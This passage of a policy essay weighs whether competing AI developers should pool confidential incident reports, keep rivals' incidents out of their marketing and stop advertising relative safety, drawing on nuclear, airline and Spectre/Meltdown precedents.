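The leading developer has the most to lose from sharing incident reports, so it is the most likely to break a promise to share them. Checks by an intermediary would help distinguish a company that withholds reports from one that has little to report because it monitors poorly.

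Companies can share lessons and still compete on safety. Sharing does make private safety research a little less profitable, because a developer that finds a good fix has to tell its rivals. The lower profit matters less for containment, because a developer needs to control its own agents whether or not its rivals can control theirs.

### Keeping a rival's incidents out of marketing

AI companies already use each other's failures to make themselves look better. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to a post linking ChatGPT to deaths by telling people not to let their loved ones use it. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied by bringing up deaths in crashes involving the Autopilot system of Tesla, another of Musk's companies. In July Anthropic listed ways its cybersecurity incidents differed from OpenAI's.

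Under a limited version of this commitment, a company would not use anything it learned from a confidential report in advertising, sales meetings or briefings to journalists, even if the report later leaked. This is an ordinary confidentiality term, so it should be fairly safe legally. It would also reduce the risk that a competitor's sales staff would tell customers about the incident.

A promise to stay silent about a rival's public incidents is harder to justify. Anthropic's comparison made Anthropic look good, but it also gave customers useful information about how its newest model behaved. Competitors that agreed to withhold such facts could face an antitrust challenge, though each company could adopt the policy on its own with much less risk. Journalists, regulators and outside testers would still discuss the incidents, but customers would no longer hear from some of the best-informed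 critics.

The company with the fewest known incidents would be most tempted to break either promise, and a remark in a private sales meeting is hard to detect. Even so, the limited version seems worth adopting because it protects companies that report honestly and takes almost nothing from customers.

### Giving up safety as a selling point

Anthropic would lose the most if developers stopped advertising that they were safer than their rivals. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said it suspected the model was "the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". It also claimed that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) than any other frontier model.

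Airlines can defend their silence because passengers can't reliably tell which of two major airlines is safer on the same route. AI developers can't make this argument about every kind of safety, since FAR.AI's tests found large differences in how well leading models resist attackers. A business choosing an AI assistant to read its email has good reason to want similar comparisons for prompt injection.

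Suppose one assistant costs a business $100,000 a year more than another, but reduces the chance of a $10m data leak from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safer assistant is worth the extra money because it reduces the expected loss by $200,000. If neither developer can advertise the difference and no tester publishes it, the business will probably buy the cheaper one, and the safer developer will have less reason to keep spending on protection.

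A joint promise not to advertise relative safety is also the legally riskiest part of the norm, because it resembles the American carmakers' alleged agreement not to seek publicity for their pollution controls. New developers would have another reason to object, because better safety may be one of the few ways they can win customers from larger companies.

Supporters of the airline norm can reply that companies will hide incidents if they compete on safety. This is a strong argument against advertising low incident counts, which rewards companies for hiding incidents or monitoring poorly. It is much weaker against advertising the results of a test that anyone can repeat, because a company can't improve its score by hiding incidents. Developers could continue to compete on independent tests while individually refusing to advertise incident counts. If they wanted to make that refusal a joint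 rule, they could at least argue that such counts mislead customers.

### Whether developers would keep their promises

Optimists can point to the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes lessons between companies in confidence. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant threatened every company. The institute could also put pressure on a company that ran its plants badly. Regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, and the institute's harsh criticism of the plant's owner helped force out senior executives.

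AI developers, like nuclear operators, may suffer for each other's failures. The FTC is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and new laws would apply to both. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and rarely competed for customers, so they didn't have the same commercial reasons to stay silent about incidents. They were also overseen by a strong federal regulator.

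Having few developers makes promises easier to monitor, though it makes anonymity harder. Five companies form only ten pairs, and their safety staff often know each other. Employees also move between companies. The Straits Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Employees who change companies spread expectations about what a responsible company should do and make it riskier for a developer to hide a serious incident from its competitors.

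Cybersecurity offers a precedent for cooperation between rivals. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors, later known as Spectre and Meltdown. Competing chipmakers, software companies and cloud providers worked on repairs in secret until January 2018, when growing speculation forced them to announce the problem a few days early. Smaller cloud companies complained that they had been left out. However, the flaws affected many companies' products at once, which made cooperation more attractive than it would be for a reward failure in one developer's model.

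A sceptic can answer that these precedents did not involve the competitive pressure that AI companies face. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that might weaken its safeguards to keep up with a rival may also stop sharing incidents if that rival pulls ahead.

Foreign and open-weight developers create a different problem. If an American exchange sends detailed reports to DeepSeek or Moonshot, it gives competitive intelligence to companies that Anthropic has accused of copying its models. Without the reports, those companies may repeat the same failures, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the lessons about containment after members have fixed a failure would help outsiders without revealing much about training.

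Companies that refuse to join would do less harm to an exchange of incident lessons than to an agreement not to advertise on safety. A warning about package services would still help Google if xAI stayed out of the exchange. But if Google agreed not to advertise its safety and xAI claimed to be safer, Google would lose sales.

Some outsiders also fear that the leading developers will use safety to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused them of forming a "cartel". *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Both men run competing companies, so they have their own interests to protect. But if only the largest developers receive warnings, newer ones have to learn the same lessons from their own accidents.

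An exchange can reduce this danger by admitting any developer that protects confidential reports and submits its own verified reports. It can also keep product plans out of the reports and publish its lessons after a fixed delay. If Cohere or Meta met those terms and the founders still refused to admit them, the founders would struggle to give a safety reason.
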